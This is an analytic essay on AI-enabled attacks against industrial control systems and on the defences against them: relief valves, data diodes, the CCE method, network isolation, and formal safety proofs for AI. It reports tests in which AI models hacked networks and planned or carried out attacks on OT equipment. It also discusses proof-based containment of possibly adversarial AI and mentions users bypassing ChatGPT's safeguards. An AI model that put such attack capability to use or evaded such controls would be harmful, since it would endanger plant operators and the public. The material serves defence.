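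Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. A set-up error gave the model a head start, and again no security team was on duty. Even if a real attack cost a hundred times as much, many criminal groups could afford it.

The consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models in an isolated laboratory with real industrial controls. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. They found their way around unfamiliar systems, tried other approaches when blocked, and moved physical equipment. One model started from a compromised device at the network's edge and reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. In September, *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests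 using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) described a report that Claude could help attackers develop strategies against controllers that water utilities use.

The security firm Frenos tested whether AI models could plan an attack, without having them carry it out. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that ten models received information about possible targets and had to plan the steps to a given goal. Together they made 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. Three models succeeded about 90 per cent of the time, but three others that Frenos considered among the most advanced succeeded only 18 to 32 per cent of the time. Among models with freely downloadable weights, the best foreign one succeeded in 36 per cent of its attempts and the best American one in 5 per cent.

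Downloadable models matter because their users can run them without the developer's supervision. They are well behind the best closed models on these figures, which leaves plant owners some time. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether some advanced ones scored low because they lacked the ability or because they refused to help. Its researchers used a simple set-up and think better tools would have raised the scores.

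None of these tests covers everything an attack like Triton requires. The models in the Frenos test received information about their targets, whereas the intruders at the Saudi refinery had to collect it themselves. Causing an explosion also takes detailed knowledge of the plant, and perhaps real equipment to practise on. But the intruders spent much of their time finding their way through networks and studying unfamiliar controllers, and the models are already good at both. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that patience isn't a problem for AI either. A long reconnaissance like the one in Ukraine costs much less when nobody has to be paid to do it.

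### Why last year's rate may not hold

Attack rates depend on how many people can afford an attack and think it worth the cost. Suppose ten groups would attack a certain kind of plant if doing so cost a million dollars, and 500 would if it cost ten thousand. A new tool that cut the cost from a million dollars to ten thousand would increase the number of likely attackers fiftyfold, even if nothing at the plant had changed. Records from before the tool appeared would not reflect the increase.

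Attackers' costs may now be falling quickly. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length, in hours of human work, of the hacking tasks that the best AI models complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or roughly a sixfold increase in a year, and the next two models it tested exceeded that trend. AISI warns that the estimate rests on few models and few long tasks, and that it doesn't show how models would perform against defended systems. The trend is a reason to distrust an old attack rate, but it can't be used to calculate a new one, because longer tasks don't translate directly into more attacks.

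Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses, which could make attacks expensive again. But industrial plants are slow to benefit. Sabin points out that testing and upgrading their systems can interrupt services people depend on, and that many operators lack staff and money. After Stuxnet, the manufacturer of the engineering software took about two years to correct one of the flaws the worm had used, and in 2013 Langner found that others still had no patch.

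The vessel in the worked example might keep the same two channels for twenty years. If the rate of successful attacks on such plants rose from one in 100,000 years to one in 1,000 years during that time, the true accident rate would rise from 1.2 to 20 times the certified figure. The valves would still pass their yearly test, and the calculated failure probability would still be 0.00053.

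## What still protects a plant after a breach

The pressure vessel in the worked example depended on two programmable channels, so an intruder who could reprogram both could burst it. Plants also have defences that don't depend on a program, and each relies on a different assumption. A relief valve works even when an attacker controls every computer in the plant, as long as nobody tampers with the valve. A data diode helps only if nobody carries the attack past it by hand. Manual operation requires working equipment and enough trained people to run it.

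### Protections without a program

In a relief valve, a spring holds a disc over an opening in the vessel. The gas pushes on the disc with a force equal to its pressure times the disc's area. If the area is 10 square centimetres and the valve should open at 100 bar, engineers set the spring to push back with 10,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a tonne. Above 100 bar the gas overcomes the spring, the disc lifts and gas escapes. When the pressure drops far enough, the spring closes the valve.

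A spring-loaded relief valve has no sensor, controller or power supply, so no program can raise the pressure at which it opens. To disable it, someone would have to go to the valve and adjust the spring or block the outlet. The exhaust valves at Natanz lacked this protection because small controllers operated them.

Relief valves still corrode and stick, but an attacker who controls only computers can't cause these faults, so failure rates remain a fair guide to them even during an attack. Suppose the vessel's relief valve would fail on one demand in 100. With one successful attack every 1,000 years, the accident rate without the valve was 0.00105 per year. The valve would reduce that to about one burst in 95,000 years, which is within the owner's limit of one in 10,000 years.

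That result assumes the attacker can't tell which valves have stuck. Someone who reads the maintenance records could pick a vessel whose valve is overdue for a test. It also assumes the valve is large enough. An attacker can't reprogram a relief valve, but engineers often size these valves on the closure assumption that unrelated faults won't happen at the same moment. If a vessel has three inlets that can each admit 10 kilograms of gas a second, a valve sized for one stuck inlet releases 10 kilograms a second. An attacker who opens all three inlets and shuts the outlet adds 30, so the pressure keeps rising.

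A steam turbine that spins too fast can tear itself apart. A mechanical overspeed trip guards against this with a spring-loaded bolt mounted slightly off-centre inside the shaft. The force pushing the bolt outwards grows with the square of the speed, so at 3,300 rpm it is 21 per cent greater than at a normal 3,000. If the spring gives way at that force, the bolt moves out, strikes a lever and releases the latch holding the steam valve open, and another spring closes the valve. Many newer turbines have electronic trips instead, which are easier to test but usually depend on software.

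A hardwired interlock blocks a dangerous action with switches and wiring. *CCE Phase 4* (Miller and Freeman, 2020), a guide from Idaho National Laboratory, gives the example of a storage tank filled by a pump that a controller turns on and off. A separate float switch cuts the pump's power when the liquid rises too high. An attacker can still command the pump to run, but the motor has no electricity. The switch protects only against overfilling by that pump, so the attacker could still leave the tank empty, or overfill it if liquid can enter another way.

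The devices that still protect a plant after a breach keep people and equipment safe by stopping or venting the process. They don't protect the plant's output, and an attacker who only wants a shutdown can cause one by triggering them.

Relief valves and trips also don't prevent damage below their limits. An attacker could swing the vessel's pressure between 20 and 95 bar thousands of times without lifting the relief valve, and the metal might eventually crack at a pressure the valve permits. If Langner is right, Stuxnet's developers wanted this kind of slow wear. If anyone could build a trip for such rotors, one set 10 per cent above the centrifuges' normal speed would have ended the high-speed attack at 69,300 rpm, but it would not have prevented the low-speed attack.

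### Barriers set by hardware

A data diode is typically an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other. The receiving end can't produce light, so no command can travel back, whatever software an attacker installs there. The receiving end also can't signal that a message was lost, so the plant may have to send important data more than once.

Some controllers have a physical switch that blocks program changes. If the switch works through the controller's own software, malware that alters that software can bypass it, as Triton's backdoor did. A switch that physically disconnects the circuit for writing to permanent memory gives stronger protection, because no code can reconnect it. Malware could still run in working memory until someone restarts the controller.

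Both barriers have to let legitimate changes through. Staff still carry updates past a diode by hand, and an engineer who turns the key loads whatever program the workstation supplies, even one an attacker has altered. Langner adds that contractors often work at the control cabinet, where no network filter can check what is on their laptops.

Isolation also makes maintenance harder. Someone has to obtain each security patch, check it and take it inside, so known flaws stay unpatched for longer. An outside security team can read logs that leave through a diode, but it can't log in to investigate or stop an attack, so the plant needs people on site who can.

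The delay in patching matters less if few attackers can reach the flaws. Patrick Miller, a consultant, argues in Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* that control systems can't keep to a three-day patching schedule as AI speeds up attacks, but owners can control how much of their equipment is exposed to the internet. This is a good reason to take equipment off the internet. But an intruder who gets into an isolated plant may find flaws that other plants fixed years ago.

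### Designing from the worst outcome

Few owners can afford mechanical protection against every possible attack, so they must choose which outcomes to make impossible. Idaho National Laboratory developed consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE) as a method for making that choice. The method assumes that the attacker is already inside, has every password, understands the plant and can get any equipment needed (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020, *CCE Phase 1*).

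The method has four phases. A team of engineers and security specialists first ranks the worst events that an attacker could cause, then maps the systems behind the highest-ranked ones. Next, it works out how an attacker would proceed and what information they would need. Finally, it changes the plant. The laboratory calls a change a protection if it makes the event impossible to cause by computer alone, and a mitigation if it only makes the attack harder, easier to notice or quicker to recover from.

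Idaho National Laboratory's *Baltavia Substation Power Outage* (2020) applies the method to a fictional country that wants to sell electricity to western Europe. Three substations deliver the exports, and an outage of six hours or more at any one of them would be intolerable. Each substation has a new battery system that powers its relays, communications and breaker controls. A crew needs three hours or more to reach a site, and run-down batteries can take 24 hours to recharge.

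In the first phase, the team rates each of four possible attacks 1, 3 or 5 for how widely it spreads, how long the outage lasts, and how much doubt remains about the system after repairs. The team gives duration triple weight and doubt double weight.

| Attack | Spread | Duration | Doubt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the breakers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Cut the substation's communications | 1 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
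| Open the breakers and disable the control centre's servers | 3 | 3 | 5 | 22 |
| Secretly run down the batteries, then open the breakers | 3 | 5 | 5 | 28 |

The weights are a matter of judgement, but any positive weights would give the same ranking, because each attack in the table scores at least as high as the one above it on every measure. The ratings could still be wrong, and the method can't rank an attack that nobody on the team thought of.

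The battery attack ranks worst because it removes the means of recovery. Operators can normally reclose an opened breaker from the control centre, but not when the substation's controls have no power. The batteries recharge from the lines that the breakers connect, so they cannot recharge once the breakers are open.

In the second phase, the team collects everything an attacker would need to know and records where the utility keeps it. In this example, a single file server holds the breaker diagrams, the procedure for isolating a station, the on-call list and the names of everyone with remote access. In the third phase, the team uses this information to write detailed attack plans.

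In the fourth phase, the team recommends removing remote access to the battery controller. Operators would still see its alarms through hardwired contacts or a separate network. At fixed intervals, staff would also check a second reading from a voltage monitor with no network connection. The team also suggests moving one of the batteries' power supplies to a point that the substation's controller can't disconnect. Idaho National Laboratory considers complete protection unlikely if the utility keeps the battery controller accessible, unless purely electromechanical devices replace the programmable ones.

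An attacker could still open the breakers after these changes, but that attack scored 6 because operators could restore power within two hours. The changes would also force engineers to travel to the substation to adjust the battery settings.

### Whether the method works

An invented case can help explain the method, but it isn't evidence that the method works. The main account of real results comes from the laboratory itself. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) describes a first trial at Florida Power and Light as a success that changed how the company ran its digital systems. The laboratory has since carried out more than 35 training and security projects, and the programme has received over $40 million in federal funding since 2018. In a study of a natural gas company with thousands of miles of pipeline, the team narrowed the threat to a handful of compressor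 stations and digital devices.

The gas study suggests that the method can help a company decide where to spend money. The other figures measure how much people use it. Oberhaus reports no attack that the method stopped and no comparison with plants that used a different approach. Such evidence would be hard to collect because destructive attacks are rare.

There is also little evidence for the method's premise that a determined attacker will get in despite good security. Industrial Cyber asked several practitioners for documented cases. Virginia Wright and Curtis St. Michel of the laboratory cited attacks such as those on Colonial Pipeline and SolarWinds, and said many such victims may have met their industry's security standards. Matt Morris, whose company holds a licence to use the method, said there were many more cases he could not discuss, but conceded that specialists would rate the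 defences of the best-known victims from "not bad" to "not so good". These cases show that attackers get into large organisations, but not that they would have got past strong defences.

In *Consequence and INL's CCE*, Peterson (2021) objects to treating a break-in as certain, because further spending on keeping intruders out would then be pointless. He thinks owners can make a successful attack unlikely but not impossible, and should also reduce the consequences, since some consequences are unacceptable at any probability. He was disappointed that much of CCE resembles an ordinary security assessment and that it can end in ordinary security measures.

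His criticism applies more to how the laboratory promoted the method than to the method itself. A team can assume that the attacker is inside when it looks for dangerous outcomes, and still spend money on keeping attackers out. Staff can also test a protection like the float switch without a record of past attacks, by commanding the pump to run, raising the float and checking that the motor stops. No one has yet shown that teams reliably find the outcomes that matter most.

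Cost is a more practical objection. Peterson says a project takes six to twelve months and suits organisations that can afford a team from the laboratory as well as their own staff. He suggests that others list their worst outcomes and find a way to reduce each one. Morris told Industrial Cyber that some licensees had cut the first two phases from more than six months to 10–12 weeks. Two water engineers proposed checklists for smaller utilities, because water treatment is nearly the same across the United States.

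### Running a plant by hand

Crews in Ukraine restored power by hand after both blackouts. This works if the equipment is intact and the process is slow enough for people to control. Freeman and colleagues note that companies have automated some functions because nobody could perform them quickly enough by hand. There may also be too few crews. The fictional utility in the Baltavia case can staff only a limited number of substations at once, so if many were attacked, some would have to wait for a crew.

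*CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports the answers of 696 practitioners to the SANS Institute's ninth annual survey of industrial security, published in November 2026. Only 15 per cent said their critical processes could sustain safe production by hand, without central control software, for more than 48 hours. Another 34 per cent said they were partly capable, and 40 per cent did not know.

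Security chiefs were far more confident. All who answered expected their plants to keep running if attackers took over their company's office systems. Of these, 38 per cent expected to run indefinitely with the control network cut off, and 62 per cent to manage temporarily on manual controls.

The two groups answered different questions, so the contrast is weaker than it looks. A plant that loses only its office network may still have working control software, and "temporarily" could mean less than 48 hours. SANS also cautions that the sample of chiefs was smaller. Zorz describes the practitioners as the people who would run the manual controls, but Muncaster calls them IT and security professionals. If Muncaster is right, some of the 40 per cent may not have known because they don't run the plant.

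Even so, the chiefs have little testing to support their confidence. In Jason Christopher's survey report, only 14 per cent reported routine technical tests of their defences. Plant managers, engineers and operators have to attend 58 per cent of the companies' practice exercises, compared with 83 per cent for office IT security staff.

Manual operation also depends on experience that a company can easily lose. In the survey, 68 per cent of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create a severe risk. Among companies that tested their recovery plans at least yearly and fully included industrial systems in them, 46 per cent expected to restart their most critical site within a day, compared with 27 per cent of all respondents. These are predictions, and testing may not explain the difference, because well-run companies may both test more and recover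 faster for other reasons.

Staff can switch to manual control only once they realise something is wrong. Companies in the survey detected 41 per cent of incidents within 24 hours. Zorz describes this as a fall from more than half in 2025, but SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025) put that year's figure at "nearly half", so the drop was probably smaller.

The reports also disagree about the rise in incidents. Muncaster's figures for the share of organisations affected imply an increase of about 1.5 times in a year, whereas Zorz reports 1.7. The 2025 survey had just over 330 respondents, fewer than half as many as in 2026, so some of the change may reflect who answered. In 2026, 72 per cent of incidents caused downtime, and the longest shutdown lasted a year. The share of respondents reporting an effect on safety rose from 8 to 13 per cent.

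Early detection can help even when a company fails to remove the intruders. According to Miller and Freeman, one Ukrainian power company found attackers in its office network months before the 2015 blackout. The company failed to shut them out, but it may have escaped the attack because it made their work harder.

### Official advice on isolation

Governments now advise operators to prepare to run their plants while disconnected from every other network. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) set a target of three months in isolation without losing critical services. CISA, the US cyber security agency, announced its own version in May 2026. SecurityWeek reports that the US version aims for weeks or even months of isolation and assumes that attackers may already be inside the control network. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New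 Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) that the programme isn't binding, but expects regulators and courts to refer to it after an incident.

*CI Fortify* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), published in July 2026 by the two agencies, the FBI and international partners, gives operators detailed instructions. They should identify the systems they can't do without, the customers who depend on them most, and every connection to the outside. They should then group equipment by importance, build points where they can cut the connections, and test a plan for cutting them.

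The agencies distinguish separation from isolation. Separate networks share no active equipment, such as switches, routers or servers. Isolation is the ability to disconnect a network and keep it running. A plant can therefore exchange data with its offices in normal times and disconnect from them when a threat appears.

For a fictional electricity company, the agencies suggest five stages. The company first blocks staff who work from home, then remote access from within its own sites. Next it cuts the links between its office and control networks, then less important links to other companies' control networks. Finally, it isolates the vital systems completely. The company should decide in advance what will trigger each stage.

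Cutting the link between a control network and the office network can stop the control network from working properly if it has hidden dependencies, such as a clock signal, login service or backups supplied by the office network. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing only some may miss a dependency. It also advises keeping a paper copy of the isolation plan and watching for accidental reconnection.

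The agencies call physical isolation the most effective protection but accept that it isn't feasible everywhere. Operators with widely scattered sites may have to use a telephone company's lines. The agencies advise them to treat those lines as hostile and encrypt the traffic with dedicated equipment. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025) recommends moving essential remote access from the public internet to a private network. The Polish attack showed that the owner also has to check what else can connect to that network.

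Cutting the connections removes an intruder's remote control, but it doesn't stop malware already inside that can act on its own, as Stuxnet and Industroyer could. Isolating a plant in a crisis protects it best if staff do so before the attackers finish preparing.

### The dispute over air gaps

Langner considers it ignorant to recommend air gaps as the remedy for attacks like Stuxnet, since Stuxnet crossed one. He agrees that separating networks is good, but thinks it is not sufficient. He is equally doubtful about anti-virus software, patches and systems that monitor network traffic for attacks. In his view, an effective defence takes years of changes to how plants are organised and built.

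Supporters of stricter isolation can point to simpler attacks. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that attackers hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the devices should never have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with unrelated equipment. An industry coalition responded by asking CISA for binding rules on federal agencies' own control systems. CISA has urged water companies to take exposed controllers off the internet as soon as possible, according to Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT*.

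An air gap also makes it harder for attackers to correct mistakes. After Triton's first failure, the intruders at the Saudi refinery could install a revised version over the same connections. Against an isolated safety system, they would have needed someone to carry in each new version and perhaps bring back information about what had gone wrong. Stuxnet's developers overcame this, but with resources that few attackers have.

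Langner shows that an air gap does not make a plant safe, though it may still keep out most attackers. His warning matters most where managers neglect other defences because the plant is isolated, for example by trusting any laptop that a known contractor brings in.

Peterson judges security spending by how much risk the next dollar or hour removes, so the best choice varies by plant. A water company with a controller on the public internet should disconnect it first, which costs little and blocks anyone who finds the device by scanning. A plant already as isolated as Natanz would gain little from another network barrier and more from checking contractors' laptops and fitting relief valves and interlocks that no laptop can reprogram.

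## What a safety guarantee can claim in a controlled environment

Every safety guarantee depends on conditions. A relief valve, for example, provides protection only if nobody tampers with its spring. A plant's safety guarantee usually depends on the closure assumption. Some researchers want to use mathematical proofs of safety to protect people from advanced AI, and those proofs would also depend on conditions.

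### A bound with two terms

Suppose engineers prove that if a set of assumptions, A, holds for a year, the chance of harm in that year is at most some small number. Harm can occur whether or not A holds, so

P(harm) = P(harm given A) × P(A) + P(harm given not A) × P(not A)

No probability is greater than 1. Replacing P(A) and P(harm given not A) with 1 can therefore only make the right-hand side larger, which gives an upper limit:

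P(harm) ≤ P(harm given A) + P(not A)

A better proof lowers only the first term. The table shows the limit on the yearly chance of harm for two proofs. While A holds, one allows harm once in a million years and the other once in a billion years.

| How often closure fails | Proof to one in a million | Proof to one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 years | 0.001001 | 0.001000001 |
| Once in 100,000 years | 0.000011 | 0.000010001 |
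| Once in a million years | 0.000002 | 0.000001001 |

If closure fails once in 1,000 years, making the proof a thousand times stronger lowers the limit by about 0.1 per cent. Keeping the weaker proof but making closure failures ten times rarer lowers it by about 90 per cent. The stronger proof lowers the limit substantially only when closure failures are about as rare as the harm allowed under the weaker proof.

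The limit can be too pessimistic, because some closure failures are harmless. If one in ten failures led to harm, the chance of harm in the first row would be about 0.0001, and the stronger proof would still lower it by only 1 per cent. Harm is much more likely when closure fails because an attacker has broken in to do damage, so the chance of harm is then closer to the limit.

Some proofs rule out harm completely while their assumptions hold, so the chance of harm is at most the chance that an assumption fails. Most proofs have several assumptions, and the chance that at least one fails can be as high as the sum of their individual chances of failing. For example, a proof about a controller's program may depend on four assumptions: that engineers specified the right behaviour, that the hardware works, that the proof-checking software is sound, and that nobody has replaced the program. If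 each assumption has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, the chance of harm is at most 0.004 per year.

The last of these assumptions depends on attackers, so it has no stable failure rate. Engineers can avoid inventing one by stating the assumption as a condition, for instance that the vessel will burst less than once in a million years as long as nobody can write to its controllers. The owner can then check who can write to them.

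### Proposals to prove AI systems safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI systems should have to provide conditional guarantees of this kind. Each guarantee would have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that, according to the model, the system meets the specification. For an AI system that runs the pressure vessel, the model would relate valve positions to pressure, the specification might require the pressure to stay below 100 bar, and the verifier would check that no command the system can give breaks that rule.

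The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Either way, the world model should cover every effect that matters to the specification and use the worst case wherever an effect is uncertain.

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can't provide a safety guarantee. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without an accident has shown its safety only under similar conditions, and other drivers may behave more aggressively once they are used to such cars. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite bridge building, where better theory cut the collapse rate from about 25 per cent per decade for bridges built in the 1870s to less than 0.4 per cent. The comparison supports using theory to protect against wind and load, but attackers seldom search bridges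 for weak points.

A controlled environment makes the world model easier to build. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers have written adequate models by hand where the surroundings are "known or controllable", as they have for aircraft controllers. For an AI system that deals with the public or the economy, another AI system would probably have to learn the model from data.

The paper also shows how an imperfect model weakens a guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, a system that is proved safe for *n* steps will actually be safe with a probability of at least

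(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

Suppose a controller acts once a second and *ε* is one in a million. The guaranteed probability of safety is then about 92 per cent over one day and 7.5 per cent over 30 days. A plant that runs for years would need a far more reliable model. An attacker also makes *ε* hard to estimate, because they can create the conditions in which the model is wrong.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) treat the AI system as the adversary. They are mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. They want powerful AI to consist of proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Computers would run no other code, and machines such as DNA synthesisers would act only when given a proof that the action was safe.

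This plan relies on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. One existing proof checker has only 300 lines of code. An untrusted AI system could therefore write both the program and the proof, as long as people wrote the checker. The computer that runs the checker would also need protection, since fast16 made engineers' own computers produce false results.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to controllable AGI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, according to which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI system may find.

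A safety proof applies to a formal description of the computer. An attacker can use anything the computer physically does, including what the description omits, so a proven property can still fail in practice. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise part of this problem when they list limiting the error in formal descriptions of hardware as an unsolved challenge. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a complex system that has no proof, but it does not show that a system with a proof is safe.

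In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark also argues that AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as the United States bans the sale of drugs without them.

### How the hardware would resist tampering

A computer that blocks unproved code offers little protection if someone can replace its chip. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want hardware with sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, and electric and magnetic fields. If the sensors detected tampering, the device would warn the rest of its network and erase its cryptographic keys, the secret numbers it needs to prove its identity. Some devices would also disable themselves by blowing internal fuses, or destroy any dangerous materials they held.

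A device that destroys its own keys when its sensors detect tampering is less rewarding to steal or alter. Attackers also gain an easy way to disable it, since they only need to trigger the sensors, a risk Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge. In a laboratory, a machine that stops working may be acceptable, but losing an industrial controller can black out a district or stop a refinery.

An attacker might also corrupt the hardware before delivery. Researchers have built a chip with a hidden component that slowly stores charge when the chip runs a rare instruction and eventually opens a backdoor. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend protected factories, records of where each part has been, and designs that are easier to inspect. To guard against falsified readings, they suggest comparing several sensors that measure the same thing. The comparison fails if the attacker can alter enough of the sensors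 together, as with the pipe meters.

The plan would assume that the device's sensors detect all tampering, rather than that nobody tampers with the device. The new assumption may be more likely to hold, but someone has to justify it with physical tests. Tegmark and Omohundro present proving that a device detects every physically possible attack as a goal for research.

### Objections and replies

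Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that the physical world rarely fits into a formal model. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he argues, it would be very hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and he is puzzled that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them.

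In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) writes that he likes formal verification and supports trying many approaches to AI safety, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated some of the critics' points in the original paper. They say that a world model needs only as much detail as the specification requires and should include its own uncertainty. They add that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

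Proponents of safety guarantees also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker has to predict the results of one plan, whereas a verifier needs a model that is right about every plan the attacker might choose. Stuxnet's developers understood the valves and rotors at Natanz well enough to damage them, but that knowledge would not have been enough to prove the plant safe.

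Dickson's objection is weaker for a pressure vessel than for a chatbot. Engineers understand how gas behaves in a closed vessel, and they can measure its pressure and temperature. They can write "below 100 bar" as a formula, while Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harmful" advice is hard to define formally. But engineers can trust their measurements of the starting conditions only if nobody has falsified the sensor readings, so Dickson's point about data applies more strongly in a controlled environment than his point about incomplete rules.

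In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic calls it "risible" to claim that researchers will be able to specify and verify nontrivial safety properties. The critic supports monitoring AI systems while they run, but thinks it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. Monitoring is still useful if the guarantee is conditional, because the proof limits harm while its assumptions hold and monitoring can reveal when they stop holding. Another commenter agrees that most of the programme is immature but would keep the part about using AI to secure software, which is also the part with the most evidence.

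### An attack on a verified helicopter

The best-known practical test was HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and a Boeing helicopter, and how a red team of professional testers tried to break in.

The red team had six weeks and all the source code and design documents. It had taken control of the quadcopter in flight before the software was rebuilt, but after the first phase it could not break in remotely. The researchers had proved that the new software would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and that every valid message that reached the quadcopter would eventually affect its motors. The second proof did not cover jamming, which stops messages before they arrive.

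In the second, harder phase, the researchers divided the mission computer into two partitions that could communicate only through approved channels. One partition held the critical software, and the other held an ordinary Linux system with an unverified camera program. A microkernel called seL4, the small core of an operating system, kept the partitions apart. The researchers gave the red team full administrator rights inside the Linux partition, so it could run any program there. The team destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying, but in six weeks it could not leave the partition or disturb the flight.

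DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the team later repeated the test with the helicopter in flight and two pilots aboard, and that the red team failed again. The pilots noticed no difference in how the aircraft handled. Hackers at DEF CON, a security conference, also failed to break into a drone protected this way.

The third phase tested two routes that attackers have used against industrial plants. In one test, a maintenance worker loaded malicious software, and in the other, a camera arrived with malicious software already installed. Neither attack could make the helicopter leave its permitted area.

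These results show that a small verified component can contain an attacker who is already inside the system. The researchers didn't have to verify the camera program or predict what the red team would do to it, because the isolation proof covered any program in that partition.

Both accounts of HACMS come from people or agencies that ran the programme, so neither is independent. The rules excluded physical attacks on the aircraft, and the researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly. HACMS therefore tested the proofs under their own assumptions and provides little evidence about whether those assumptions would hold in service. The proofs also took a lot of work. The seL4 microkernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and proving it correct took 480,000 lines of proof and 11 person-years, plus nine more person-years to develop the tools.

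### Where verified software fails

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for faults in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each ran on several computers that had to keep their data consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk.
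- Three were in the verification tools.
- Two were in the specifications.

The faults that researchers found in more than eight months of searching were concentrated in a few hundred lines of code at the boundary between the verified software and everything else. None was in the verified protocols. Similar systems without proofs often have bugs in their protocols, so the proofs apparently worked.

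One system assumed that its network would deliver each message exactly once, but used a type of connection that can lose or repeat messages. Even without an attacker, a repeated message could overwrite a newer value with an old one. In another system, a client could hide a second command inside an ordinary request, which would mainly be useful to an attacker. Two of the bugs in the verification tools could make them accept incorrect programs as proved correct.

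The sample was small, and all three systems were prototypes. But CompCert, a compiler that translates programs into processor instructions, had a similar record. Fisher and colleagues report that random testing found 325 bugs in a range of compilers. The few in CompCert were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. Testing that used six years of processor time found no incorrect translation in the verified part.

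Fonseca and colleagues recommended testing the boundary code and the specifications instead of trusting them, and built tests that detected 13 of the 16 bugs. *MutDafny* (2025) tests specifications by making a small deliberate error in a verified program and running the verifier again. If the altered program still passes, the specification may be too weak to exclude that error. The study applied this method to 118,458 pairs of original and altered programs. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026) examined how open-source projects use another form of automatic verification and found specification errors in 35 test programs across ten projects.

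Even seL4 has had faults in its assumptions. Its July release notes (seL4, 2026) list two flaws that affected verified versions because the proofs assumed that the operations involved would work correctly. One could crash the whole system and had been present in every earlier version for the affected type of processor. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, developers then audited code that the proofs do not cover, and Anthropic reported some of the problems they fixed. Developers have also extended the proofs to cover isolation between programs on 64-bit Arm processors.

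### Proofs written by AI

AI has made proofs much easier to produce, as Tegmark and Omohundro predicted. In one project, ten AI agents wrote a file-compression program and proved it correct. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent then ran 105 million tests on it in April 2026. The tests found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they found one in the supporting software that every program in that language depends on, and a different fault in an unverified part that reads archive files. Both faults were outside the verified code, the same pattern Fonseca and colleagues had found nine years earlier.

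*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) examines a larger project, OSS-Verify, by Anthropic and the company Theorem. Its AI agent works on open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Many libraries already have a short test program that feeds them random data. The agent proves that this test program will not crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Across 123 libraries, the project produced machine-checked proofs and uncovered hundreds of bugs. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, but people don't need to read it because an independent checker verifies it.

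Lim and colleagues show with an example how such a proof can be correct and still miss a serious bug. A library reads from a 64-byte store of data. A program asks for 40 bytes and then for another 40, although only 24 are left. The library should reduce the second request to 24, but it compares the request with the full 64 bytes and reads 16 bytes past the end. The developers' test program reads only once, so the proof that it never crashes is correct, but any normal program that reads twice can trigger the bug.

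They conclude that the main difficulty is now deciding what to prove, rather than how to prove it. They suggest replacing the old test programs with new ones that cover every permitted sequence of requests, and have published such programs for 29 libraries. The new programs are harder to prove safe because the sequences can be any length. The proofs also hold only if the program using the library follows the library's rules, and an intruder who has taken over that program may not follow them.

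### Ways to repair a guarantee

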